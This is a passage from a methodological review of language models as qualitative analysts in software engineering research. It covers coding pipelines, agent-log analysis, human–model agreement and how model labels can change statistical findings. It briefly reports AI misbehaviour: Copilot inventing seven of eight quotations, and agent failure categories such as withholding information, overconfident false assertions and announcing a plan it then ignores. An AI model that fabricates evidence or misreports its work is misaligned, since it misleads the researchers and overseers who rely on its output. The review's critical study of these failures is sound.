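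*Can Large Language Models Serve as Data Analysts?* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2024) presented an early system for analysing software engineering data. Users could upload a text or link to an online discussion and choose one of five methods, including thematic analysis and grounded theory. For thematic analysis, the first of six agents summarised the text and removed material it classed as unnecessary, and the second coded the summary. This order is risky because the second agent doesn't work from the speaker's own words, so it can't code a remark the summary omitted, even if that remark was the only one to contradict the others.

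Rasheed and colleagues tested the system by asking ten practitioners, most of them developers, to try it and grade it. They report that 87% were satisfied, which isn't possible with ten people. Their table shows three grades of "excellent", three of "very good", and one each of "good", "satisfactory", "fair" and "not satisfied". They did not compare the output with a human analysis, so the paper's claims about accuracy are untested. Later systems had stricter tests.

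### LOGOS

One problem that these systems face is that a model can produce far more codes than anyone can use. When Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025), in *LOGOS*, had a model code 500 video transcripts without any further processing, it produced almost 16,000 different codes for each research question. Many of the codes fit only one document, so they couldn't reveal a pattern. LOGOS reduces such a list in five steps:

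1. An open model, Qwen3-32B, reads about 2,000 words at a time and writes 20 codes that bear on the research question.
2. The system groups codes with similar meanings, and a model adds broader codes for each group.
3. A smaller model compares pairs of codes in each group. It decides whether they mean the same, whether one is a special case of the other, or whether they are unrelated.
4. The system merges codes that mean the same. It folds codes that appear in fewer than six places into broader ones, and deletes them if there is no broader one.
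5. The model codes each text again from a list of up to 200 existing codes, adding a new one only if something is missing. This step can run several times.

The fourth step makes sense for 500 transcripts but could do harm in a typical interview study. If only one of 15 engineers says a popular practice makes things worse, the code for that remark may appear once or twice. LOGOS would merge it into a more general code or delete it, even though it may be the negative case the researchers most need to see.

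Pi and colleagues tested the codebooks on texts that LOGOS had not used to build them. They added up five scores, which measured how many codes were useful, how well the codes fit the text, how much of the text they covered, how little they overlapped, and how stable their frequencies were. LOGOS had the highest total on three of the five datasets, and a system called HICode had the highest on the other two. The LOGOS scores come from its best round on each dataset, which gives it a slight advantage.

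On average, 89% of the codes in LOGOS's tidier codebook were useful on new texts, compared with 21% for plain open coding. But LOGOS scored lower on fit (0.54 versus 0.64) and coverage (0.57 versus 0.67). A researcher who wants to count patterns across thousands of documents may accept that loss, but one with 15 interviews probably shouldn't.

### Matching an expert's list

Pi and colleagues also compared LOGOS with human experts on logs from teams of AI agents that had failed at their tasks. The experts' codebook had 17 entries, such as ending a task too early. LOGOS produced 286 codes, which a model condensed into 30 groups. The researchers used another prompt to match the groups to the experts' entries, then checked the matches by hand. LOGOS covered 15 of the 17 entries (88%) in its best configuration and 80% on average across configurations.

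These figures somewhat overstate performance. Three of the 17 entries are headings for the other 14, and a system that finds the specific failures will almost automatically match the headings too. Without the headings, the best result is 12 of 14. The two failures that LOGOS missed were a conversation starting over and an agent withholding information. The second is hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent from the log.

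The figures also leave out the eight groups from the model that had no counterpart in the experts' list, including "Overconfident but incorrect assertions". Pi and colleagues argue that these may be new insights and not errors. That is reasonable for exploratory work, but somebody has to check them, and the paper doesn't report doing so.

A second comparison used categories so broad that almost any competent summary of the data would have matched them. LOGOS analysed 33 videos about "vibe coding", or programming by conversing with an AI, and its eight broad groups covered all nine of the experts' categories. The experts' categories were topics such as "Goals", "Trust" and "Expertise", and "Expertise" alone matched seven of the eight groups.

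Scores for similarity of meaning are harder to pass in this way. The system in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) also refined its codebooks in rounds and beat six other systems on four of five datasets. The paper reports an average similarity of about 0.49 between the system's themes and experts' themes on two clinical datasets, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. For comparison, Markelius and colleagues measured 0.56 between the codes "Body language" and "Lifelike gestures positively noticed". Although scores from different studies aren't strictly comparable, 0.49 suggests themes that are related but not equivalent.

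LOGOS also does not produce a theory. Its codebook can record that skipping a test is a kind of poor verification, but not that time pressure leads people to skip tests. Pi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their later paper, *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), sorted 300 items of qualitative research by how far they interpret the data and by what kind of model they build, from static categories to timelines, causes and feedback loops. It found the same limitation in most automated systems, which produced shallow interpretations and static categories.

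### Theories about how agents fail

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a system meant to automate the remaining step. The system reads logs of AI agents working on tasks such as fixing bugs or shopping online. One of its own agents codes each log and attaches a short quotation to every code. A second groups the codes from 30 logs at a time into categories and proposes relations between them. A third compares these with the existing codebook and decides what to add, merge or split.

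The third agent also determines when to stop. In grounded theory, researchers stop collecting data at saturation, when new data no longer lead to new categories. AutoTraceGT stops once additions make up less than a fifth of the changes for two rounds in a row. A fourth agent then writes an explanation around one core category. Lu and colleagues report that building a complete codebook with GPT-5-mini cost $0.74 to $1.91.

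GPT-5-mini wrote the codebooks, and GPT-5 judged which of their categories matched the failure types that experts had listed from the same logs. The last column of the table is for GPT-5-mini without the repeated rounds, coding as many logs as fit into a single prompt.

| Tasks | Human failure types that AutoTraceGT covered | AutoTraceGT categories that matched a human type | Human failure types covered in a single pass |
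|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 74% | 63% | 55% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 91% | 89% | 64% |

The repeated rounds clearly helped, but the exact percentages need some caution because some don't correspond to whole numbers of categories. For instance, the experts' list for household tasks had 15 categories, and 75% of 15 is 11.25.

Lu and colleagues did more than the LOGOS study to check the model's judgments. Two graduate students labelled 100 pairs of categories as matching or not, without seeing GPT-5's answers. Their κ was 0.74 with each other and 0.66 and 0.76 with GPT-5, so GPT-5 was about as reliable as a person. The students also reviewed all 17 categories that had no human counterpart. They considered every one a real behaviour, and agreed that 14 were related to failure. One described an agent that announces a new plan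 and then carries on as before. This is decent evidence that extra categories can be useful, although the review would have been stricter if it had included some invented categories to see whether the students rejected them.

Each log also records whether the agent succeeded, so researchers can test their explanations against outcomes, which they can rarely do with interviews. AutoTraceGT analysed attempts to fix bugs and concluded that successful agents first write a small program that reproduces the bug, while failing agents often make sweeping changes without checking their assumptions. A statistical model of the outcomes supported both parts of this conclusion. The researchers call the statistical analysis exploratory, and it shows only that the behaviours and outcomes are correlated, since bugs that are easier to fix may also be easier to reproduce.

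In a stricter test, the researchers used the codebook to predict failure from the first half of each log. They measured how often a failed attempt was rated riskier than a successful one; guessing would score 50%. For bug fixing, predictions based on GPT-5-mini's codebook scored 77%, compared with 70% when the same model predicted failure directly from a few examples. With GPT-5, direct prediction did better, scoring 80% to the codebook's 77%. On customer service tasks, a codebook from a single prompt predicted failure better than AutoTraceGT's with all four models, so the more elaborate procedure doesn't always produce more useful categories.

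These results come from agent logs and are not evidence about interviews. A log shows everything an agent did, and the categories describe visible behaviour. An engineer talking about well-being may leave out the most important event or describe it only indirectly, and there is no recorded outcome to check the analyst's understanding against.

### Automated coding with a human theory

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, automated the qualitative coding but built the theory themselves. They used 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, about 12,000 pages, to explain how AI coding agents are changing code review. Gemini 2.5 Flash coded the documents with Thematic-LM, a system in which several agents code the same text and others merge the results. Of the agents that coded the text, one was neutral, one looked for ways AI weakens review, and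 one looked for ways AI strengthens it. The researchers hoped this would bring both optimistic and pessimistic readings into the codebook, whatever the model's leaning.

The result was 4,838 codes with 109,951 quotations. Thematic-LM can also develop themes, but Agarwal and colleagues chose not to use that stage because the codebook was too large for a model to consider at once and they regarded the step from codes to a causal theory as the interpretive core of the study. A model proposed a first set of themes, which they redefined, split and extended by hand. They then revised the theory many times, using the model to search the codebook for quotations that supported or contradicted each causal link.

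The finished theory has 26 concepts and 67 relationships. Its central claim is that whether AI makes software better or worse through code review depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises its reviews. A hierarchy of codes could not express this claim because it cannot show when one thing leads to another.

The coding behind the theory received less scrutiny than the theory. A stronger model checked a sample of the decisions about document relevance (κ = 0.75), but the researchers list no comparison with human coders among their safeguards. They attached quotations to all 67 relationships, and opposing quotations to the three that practitioners dispute, so readers can check the theory's claims against what people wrote. It is harder to find what Gemini missed, and 431 of the 3,100 documents contributed no quotation to the codebook.

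## Nuance, context and the researcher's own interpretation

A model's omissions are easier to find in 18 short reviews than in 3,100 documents. In *Exploring Qualitative Research Using LLMs*, Bano, Zowghi and Whittle (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify 18 user reviews of Amazon's Alexa app and explain each choice. A human analyst had classified the same reviews for an earlier study.

The categories came from Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which has ten main values, such as security, achievement and self-direction, with more specific values under each. The paper's appendix lists every classification, so readers can calculate κ for the main values.

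| Pair | Same main value | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-3.5 | 6 of 18 | 0.25 |
| Human and GPT-4 | 5 of 18 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 10 of 18 | 0.50 |

All three agreed on four reviews. These figures are rough, since six matches out of 18 are compatible with a true rate between 13% and 59%.

In one review, a user who had asked Alexa difficult things wrote that "every time she's fantastic at answering". The human analyst labelled the review with the value of self-direction, and within it curiosity, because Alexa had satisfied the user's curiosity. GPT-3.5 chose achievement and competence, and GPT-4 chose universalism and knowledge. The two models gave almost the same reason for their different labels, that the user appreciated Alexa's ability to answer difficult questions.

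The human went further and considered what the questions revealed about the user. This latent reading is plausible, but the review doesn't include the user's reason for asking. Someone testing a new gadget might have written the same sentence.

Bano and colleagues conclude that human analysts focus more on the emotional and personal side of a review, while models focus more on what the product does. Because the study had only one human analyst, we can't tell whether this is a general difference between people and models or just that analyst's habit.

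| Complaint | Human | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa doesn't listen and has a mind of its own | Self-direction (freedom) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |
| Alexa doesn't listen to the user | Conformity (obedience) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |
| Alexa ignores everyday commands | Power (authority) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |
| Alexa has selective hearing, like the user's dog | Achievement (intelligence) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |

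The human gave four different answers, and each model gave the same answer four times. The human may have noticed differences in wording that the models missed, or may have been inconsistent. A second analyst could have helped decide which.

Counting only main values also hides some partial agreement. When a user complained that Alexa shared data between household accounts, the human and both models labelled the specific value as privacy, but the human placed it under self-direction and the models under security. Another user wrote that Alexa did not recognise the speech of a sibling with Down syndrome. The human labelled this as equality and GPT-4 labelled it as care, but GPT-4's explanation also mentioned the lack of accessibility for people with speech difficulties, which the human considered the central issue.

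The short prompt named Schwartz's theory but did not list the values, define them or give an example. It also left out the purpose of the original analysis, which was to find values that designers of AI systems could treat as requirements. The human answers were not always better. When one user wished the app did what it was supposed to do when it was supposed to, the human chose benevolence and loyalty, while both models chose achievement, with competence or capability as the specific value. Two of the paper's authors reviewed the answers and found the models' choice more reasonable in this case. They don't report how often they preferred the models, or whether they knew which answers were human.

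Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the reviews are still useful for distinguishing the ways a model can lose nuance.

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | Tested so far | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never received the information | Written context and smaller inputs, but not tone or an organisation's history | More context, if someone has recorded it |
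| The model read the words too literally | Different prompts and codebooks, with mixed results | Clearer instructions and better models |
| The model preferred the most common interpretation | Only indirectly, through agreement between models | Asking for rival readings; better models may not be enough |
| A persuasive explanation made a weak code look sound | Only through experts' comments | Judging the code before reading the explanation |

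An interview transcript usually leaves out the speaker's tone, and it may not mention that the company laid off half the team a month earlier. The researcher who conducted the interview may know both, but a second human coder who works only from the transcript lacks this information, as does a model given the same text. Researchers can add field notes to a prompt, and some models accept audio. Written context has helped a little in labelling tasks, as in the requirements study by Shah and colleagues.

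Some context may be impossible to write down. Bano and colleagues refer to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't fully put into words. For example, a researcher who used to be a developer may sense that an answer about deadlines is evasive without being able to say why. The researcher can't put that knowledge into a prompt, though a model might still flag the answer as evasive from the text alone.

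A model can also miss part of the data without the researcher noticing. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, warn that when the input exceeds this limit, the earlier parts may be cut off or ignored. This could happen when someone uploads dozens of transcripts to a chatbot.

Literal reading caused many of the errors on security comments, but language models do not always read literally. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly explained the joke about the dog as a complaint about lack of control. The prompt used by Martinez Montes and colleagues may partly explain the low score for latent meaning in their study. Newer models probably read less literally. Salgado and colleagues cite a study by Burgess and colleagues in which more recent versions agreed better with human coders.

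*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026), by Nguyen and Welch, attributes the limitations of current models to their basic design and argues that neither better prompts nor larger models can overcome them. If this claim is about performance, the blind test by Liu and colleagues is some evidence against it, since an expert preferred the codes of the strongest newer models to those of GPT-4o. The claim may instead be about understanding, which test scores can't settle.

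A preference for common interpretations is harder to detect. Baltes and colleagues point out that a model's statistical design pushes it towards the most likely answer, which may not be the best one when a task has no single correct answer. Bano and colleagues worry about an "AI echo chamber" because their two models agreed with each other more than with the human. But the models may also have agreed because they were right, or because they came from the same company. A better test would use remarks that the speakers confirmed had an unusual meaning, and check whether models replace that meaning with a more ordinary one.

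More context would help a model recognize an unusual meaning if the rest of the interview makes it clear. A better model might not help if it is only better at predicting what most readers would think. Researchers can ask for several rival readings or raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. Salgado and colleagues suggest raising it to get alternative interpretations, but warn that this may also increase the risk of invented content.

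### An explanation that adds to the quotation

*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of how an explanation can hide a weak code, although the paper doesn't present it that way. The study used GPT-4 to code interviews about how software engineers develop interpersonal skills. One engineer said of someone, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 coded this as recognising false empathy and observing inauthentic behaviour by a manager, and explained that learning occurs when the engineer perceives a lack of authenticity in a leader.

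The quotation doesn't mention learning. The researchers had already sorted it under "observational learning", a concept from psychology, and the model's explanation linked the quotation to that concept. The rest of the interview may support the link, but the explanation would sound just as convincing if it didn't.

An explanation also may not reveal how a model reached its answer. Salgado and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning steps a model displays can differ from its internal computation. In the Alexa reviews, almost the same explanation accompanied two different values, so a researcher who found it convincing would have had no reason to prefer one value to the other.

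The experts in the study by Martinez Montes and colleagues warned about persuasive explanations, but the study did not measure their effect. Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups of reviewers the same codes, giving only one group the explanations, and comparing how many weak codes each group accepts. Better models could make the problem worse, because they will probably write more convincing explanations for their remaining errors.

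### A failed analysis, repeated in smaller steps

A dispute over Microsoft's chatbot Copilot shows that some losses come from how researchers use a model. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Copilot five published datasets on health-related topics and compared its analyses with the original ones. One dataset contained the views of 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who work with such parents.

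Copilot's eight themes for this dataset covered only the parents. It also supplied eight quotations, but it had invented seven of them and altered the other. Jowsey and colleagues noticed that Copilot tended to draw most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of text, which suggests it hardly used the rest.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, objects that the whole dataset was uploaded at once and that a single prompt asked for every phase of the analysis. The prompt also limited the answer to 800 words and asked for four to eight themes. The original researchers had ten themes with 18 subthemes, so no answer that followed the instructions could have matched their analysis.

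De Paoli repeated the analysis with GPT-4o in December 2025. The model coded one interview at a time, merged duplicate codes, and then grouped the codes into themes. It produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. In a separate run on both groups together, De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations and found all of them in the data, although the model had shortened four. With a sample of 21, the true share of invented quotations could still be as high as 13%.

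The repeat used a different model, smaller inputs and separate steps, so it can't show which change mattered most. Analysing the practitioners separately also guaranteed that they would have themes of their own. The repeat is still good evidence that Copilot's worst failures were avoidable.

Some nuance was still lost. One practitioner said that a therapy programme for parents never had any childcare, and added, "that again is a basic". The original researchers kept this remark when they quoted the passage. GPT-4o's version keeps the lack of childcare but leaves out the practitioner's judgement that childcare is a basic need, without marking the omission.

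The themes show a similar loss. The original researchers had a subtheme called "Coping strategy: Façade", which identifies a particular way of coping. The closest theme from GPT-4o was "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", which reads like what Braun and Clarke call a topic summary. De Paoli's prompt had asked for latent as well as explicit meanings, but that was apparently not enough to get them from this model. However, some of the human themes, such as "Support for children", were just as general.

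De Paoli matched nine of the 11 human themes to at least one of the model's, mostly by comparing their names. Some matches are loose, such as "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges". De Paoli presents the comparison as preliminary and does not think the model did better than the original researchers.

### The objection that better output cannot answer

Some qualitative researchers would reject a model's analysis even if these problems were solved. They argue that a model can't replace the researcher in reflexive thematic analysis, however good its output, because the researcher's perspective is part of the method.

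*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries, published in *Qualitative Inquiry* in December 2025. It calls generative AI "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

The letter gives three reasons: generative AI predicts text statistically and can't make meaning, qualitative research should remain a human practice, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* that the signatories describe these harms as more of an ethical concern than a methodological one, but consider them connected to the other two reasons.

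The invented remark about code review, "I've stopped commenting on small things," illustrates the methodological argument. A researcher who used to be a developer may recognise a habit of their own, while a former manager of developers may take it as a warning about the team. Each can ask why the remark struck them, look for evidence against their reaction in other interviews, and tell readers how their background may have shaped the analysis. The resulting theme is a particular researcher's interpretation, and that researcher can take responsibility for it.

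A model is trained on a great deal of text about code review, but it has no experience of having a colleague ignore its comment. Salgado and colleagues write that models don't hold a position in the way a researcher does, although their training data can favour some cultural norms and experiences over others. A model might produce the same theme as the former developer, word for word, but without the process that makes the theme reflexive.

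Braun and Clarke "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026). If they are right, accuracy can't qualify a model for the job, and agreement scores and blind comparisons are irrelevant. Baltes and colleagues describe a similar division in software engineering. Researchers with an interpretivist view hold that comparing one analyst's work with another's can't measure the quality of an analysis. Those with a realist view hold that several human judges, models and other data, such as whether developers marked a change as having resolved an issue, can together increase confidence in a finding.

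The objection applies to some software engineering research. Martinez Montes and colleagues had models carry out four of the six phases of reflexive thematic analysis. They describe the model as an assistant and leave reflexivity to the researcher. By the letter's standard, the work can't be divided this way, because coding is already part of the reflexive work. Their codes could still be useful, but the method would not count as reflexive thematic analysis.

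Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, go further and argue that generative AI is not methodologically valid in qualitative research, partly because nobody can fully see how a model arrives at its output. De Paoli answers that people also trust aeroplanes without understanding them. The comparison is weak, because passengers can see that aeroplanes land safely, while an interpretation has no such outcome to check. De Paoli's better answer is that human minds are not transparent either. A researcher's account of why they chose a code may also be incomplete.

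### The case for using models reflexively

At least four replies to the letter appeared in *Qualitative Inquiry* between February and June 2026, and all oppose complete rejection. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does so in its title. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, fear that rejection would isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that researchers can configure many open models themselves, and argue that the way models use context suits qualitative work.

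Of the replies to the letter, Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* agrees with it most. Greenhalgh accepts the letter's main concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but denies that they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. Greenhalgh suggests asking who has authority over the interpretation, and separating analysis led by AI from analysis led by people.

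That distinction exposes a gap in the letter's argument, because a researcher who uses a model may still be reflexive even if the model can't be a reflexive analyst. Researchers already search transcripts for keywords, though a search function doesn't make meaning either. A researcher could code the interviews alone, ask a model for passages that contradict an emerging theme, and then decide what those passages mean.

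Critics can reasonably answer that a model, unlike a keyword search, can return an interpretation as well as passages, and the researcher may adopt it before forming their own. This risk is greatest in initial coding, when the researcher is still getting to know the data. It is smaller when the researcher uses a model to challenge a theme they have already developed, so the argument for excluding models from every phase is weaker than the argument against letting them code first.

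Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that models can prompt reflexivity in researchers without being reflexive themselves. In one example, researchers used AI to analyse 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions. The AI counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, although the human analysts had dismissed it. The disagreement made them reconsider what counts as reasoning.

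A human colleague could have raised the same objection, but few teams have someone else available to read 371 transcripts. The example is less convincing as a defence of reflexive analysis, because the study reported 96% agreement between the AI and experts, which reflexive analysis does not aim for. Goh also runs a company that offers AI for qualitative research.

*DeTAILS* (2025) studied a tool for thematic analysis with a language model. The tool supported some reflexive work, but participants often questioned the AI's output instead of their own assumptions. The study describes the resulting workflow as close to codebook thematic analysis, and suggests that tools need to be deliberately designed to make researchers reflect on their own position.

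De Paoli tries to avoid the philosophical dispute by asking whether a researcher and a model, working together, can produce results close enough to those of a human analyst. This approach resembles Alan Turing's proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave. It is a sensible question for researchers who judge an analysis by its results, but similar results won't persuade those who value an analysis because of how a particular person arrived at it.

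Evidence can still settle some narrower claims. Jowsey and colleagues write that generative AI lacks the human capacity to interpret latent codes. Experts could test this by comparing latent interpretations by people and current models without knowing which were which. If the models did well, that would count against this claim but not against the argument about the researcher's position.

Much software engineering research falls outside the letter's central argument. The letter's abstract limits its methodological objection to reflexive approaches, and a team that applies a fixed codebook and reports κ is not doing reflexive analysis. The broader claim that all qualitative research should remain human needs a separate defence, because it can't be based on the special role that reflexive methods give the researcher.

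### The ISERN workshop

Experienced software engineering researchers raised similar concerns at a workshop in September 2025, though they were more willing to use models. Ornelas and colleagues organised the workshop at the annual meeting of the International Software Engineering Research Network (ISERN). The 25 participants first saw a proposed workflow in which people and a model take turns, along with the example of false empathy. They then spent 30 minutes in five groups, writing sticky notes on opportunities, limitations and recommendations for using models in open coding, theme generation and theme review.

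The groups saw clear benefits in using models for open coding, such as saving effort, handling more text and suggesting codes that the researchers had not considered. But this phase also drew the most criticism, including a note that read "where's the real human?" Two groups argued that researchers who skip manual coding lose the chance to become familiar with their data. Another observed that a model given short quotations may miss the wider context and produce plausible but shallow explanations. Participants also worried that researchers would accept a model's codes without analysing them, and that checking a very large number of codes could use up the time saved.

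Participants were more optimistic about using models to find themes. Some wrote that models find recurring patterns easily and that abstraction "works already very well". They still mentioned cost, the effort of checking, and the risk that themes would come from a model's training data rather than the interviews. The groups wrote little about reviewing themes, perhaps because they were short of time.

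The workshop shows what experienced researchers expected in 2025, not how well models perform. Nobody analysed data during the session, and presenting a workflow that already included a model may have steered the discussion towards how to use one. Ornelas and colleagues didn't count how many participants held each view, so a striking note may reflect only one person's view.

For theme generation, one group recommended that people code the data by hand and use a model only to propose themes, which people would then refine. This would keep the researchers familiar with the data. Agarwal and colleagues instead left the coding to a model and did most of the interpretation themselves.

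## How model labels can change a study's findings

Researchers usually label thousands of comments to estimate a percentage, such as how many review comments are hostile, or to make a comparison, such as whether newcomers get more hostile comments than regular contributors. A model can agree well with people and still get both wrong, because agreement scores count errors without showing whether the model labels too many or too few comments as hostile.

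Suppose people would apply the code "hostile tone" to 200 of 1,000 review comments. One model misses 40 of these and wrongly marks 40 others. These errors cancel out, so the estimated share of hostile comments is still 20%. A second model misses none but wrongly marks 80, which raises the estimate to 28%. Both models make 80 errors, and the second has a slightly higher κ (0.78 compared with 0.75) even though its estimate is wrong.

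Comparisons between groups go wrong when most of the labeling errors are in one group. Suppose that newcomers and regular contributors each received 1,000 comments, and that 20% are hostile in both groups. A model mislabels 80 terse comments to regular contributors as hostile and labels everything else correctly. Its accuracy is 96%, but its labels show 28% hostile comments for regular contributors and 20% for newcomers, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001) that doesn't exist. If the real figures were 28% and 20%, a model that missed 80 hostile comments in the higher group would hide the difference.

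In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated such errors. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug multiplied the odds of a side effect by about 2.7 (an effect of 1.0 on the logarithmic scale such analyses use). Then they added three kinds of labelling error.

| Simulated errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Each label has a 15% chance of being wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
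| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors shrank the estimated effect. Of the two more accurate sets of labels, one gave an estimate further from the truth and the other exaggerated the effect.

Yang and Wang found the same problem in real data. In a trial of reading lessons, the lessons raised pupils' essay scores by 0.44 when humans graded the essays, and by 0.19 to 0.35 depending on which of eight language models graded them. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) showed only a modest improvement, while the model closest to the original result had a correlation of 0.65. In a study of Russian state television, some models reversed the published finding.

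The prompt can have a similar effect. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that Mistral classed between 37.1% and 53.9% of opinions on abortion as "against", depending on the prompt. Human annotators classed 67.5% that way. Every prompt gave too low a figure, so an average over the prompts would also have been too low.

### Why developers change source code written by agents

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines how long lines of source code stayed unchanged and why somebody eventually changed them. The researchers followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects. Some pull requests came from people, some from agents that a developer supervises (mostly GitHub Copilot), and some from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks.

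To answer the second question, they sorted 5,303 later commits into four types: corrective (fixing a defect), perfective (improving something that exists), adaptive (adding something new) and preventive (avoiding future problems). They first used keyword rules, which look for prefixes such as "fix:" and 86 other text patterns. They then used three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which read each commit's message, file list and changes. The three models cost about $47 in total.

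Rahman also labelled 618 of the commits by hand, without seeing any classifier's output. The keyword rules agreed with these labels at κ = 0.38, and the models at 0.69 to 0.71. A second person labelled 100 of the same commits and agreed with Rahman at 0.68. On those 100, the models agreed with Rahman at 0.63 to 0.65 and with the second person at 0.70 to 0.75, so they did about as well as a human coder.

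The researchers then tested whether others change source code written by people for different reasons than source code written by agents. The table gives the p-value for each set of labels.

| Labels | Commits | Supervised agents compared with people | Devin compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 5,300 | 0.10 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,300 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5,300 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
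| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 5,300 | 0.34 | 0.998 |
| Majority of the three models | 5,300 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Rahman's labels | 618 | 0.038 | 0.37 |

These values come from a chi-square test, which calculates how many commits of each type each group would have if both groups had the same mix, then measures how far the actual counts are from those numbers. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the mixes were the same. For Rahman's labels, the researchers used a version called the Rao-Scott test, because some kinds of commit were more likely than others to be in the hand-labelled sample and the commits therefore had to be weighted.

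By Rahman's labels, 28.1% of supervised agents' changes to source code fixed defects, compared with 21.1% of people's, which a reader could take as a sign that agents write buggier programs. The difference was not significant by any model's labels or by two other ways of combining the labels (p was at least 0.31 throughout). By majority vote, the shares were 23.1% and 22.5%.

### Model error, noisy labels or chance

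Model errors seem unlikely to have hidden a real difference. The models' labels showed the difference on the 618 commits that Rahman had labelled, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.058. It disappeared only on the 4,155 commits that Rahman had not labelled (p = 0.88 for the majority vote). The models' accuracy also did not differ detectably between the groups. Errors could explain the result only if the models had labelled the hand-labelled commits more accurately than the rest, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

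Noise in the human labels is a more serious possible explanation for the difference, since agreement between two people was only 0.68. Rahman and colleagues call the difference fragile for this reason. But the difference also appears in the models' labels for the same commits, which were made without access to Rahman's labels, so it can't just reflect one person's habits.

The remaining possible explanation is the choice of commits. Even if there were no real difference, a p-value of 0.038 or lower would turn up about once in 26 tests, and the researchers made two comparisons. The usual Bonferroni correction doubles the p-value to 0.076, which is no longer significant. Under the majority vote, the share of defect fixes among the hand-labelled commits was 6.6 percentage points higher for supervised agents than for people. Among the other commits, it was 0.3 points lower. By a rough calculation,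 the difference between these two results is a little under two standard errors, which is unusual but well within the range of chance.

The sample may also have been unrepresentative. More than half of it came from an earlier version of the dataset that tracked lines less accurately. The researchers found no difference between labelled and unlabelled commits in project, month or message length, but the two groups could still differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, the researchers attribute the result to the sample and don't treat it as evidence about all the commits. This seems right, and it means that 618 careful human labels were more misleading here than 5,300 labels from models.

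The keyword rules produced a false positive, a clear difference between Devin and people that neither the models nor Rahman's labels confirmed. The rules classify commits by wording, so they labelled one that tidied formatting as a defect fix because its message began with "fix:". They labelled 584 commits corrective that all three models put in the same other category, and the reverse happened with only 57. The rules also failed to classify 12.2% of people's source code changes but only 4.3% of Devin's. The two groups therefore probably word their commit messages differently, and a classifier that depends on wording can report this as a difference in purpose.

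The choice of classifier can reverse the direction of a result. Xia and Miller reported that source code from agents needs more defect fixes than source code from people. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data, the rate of defect fixes for agents' code was 32% lower than for people's code when the labels relied mainly on keywords, and 37% higher when the labels came from models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

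Labels were only one of nine choices that the researchers varied. The statistical method mattered more to the findings on how long Devin's source code lasts. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed Devin's lines sooner than human-written ones when every line was treated as independent. Only three showed this after allowing for lines in the same project often changing together. Source code from supervised agents lasted longer than human source code in 24 of 44 analyses and for less time in one.

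### How often the choice of model changes the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels change a study's findings. The title alludes to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher can do the same with language models by trying different models and prompts, but can also get a wrong result by accident.

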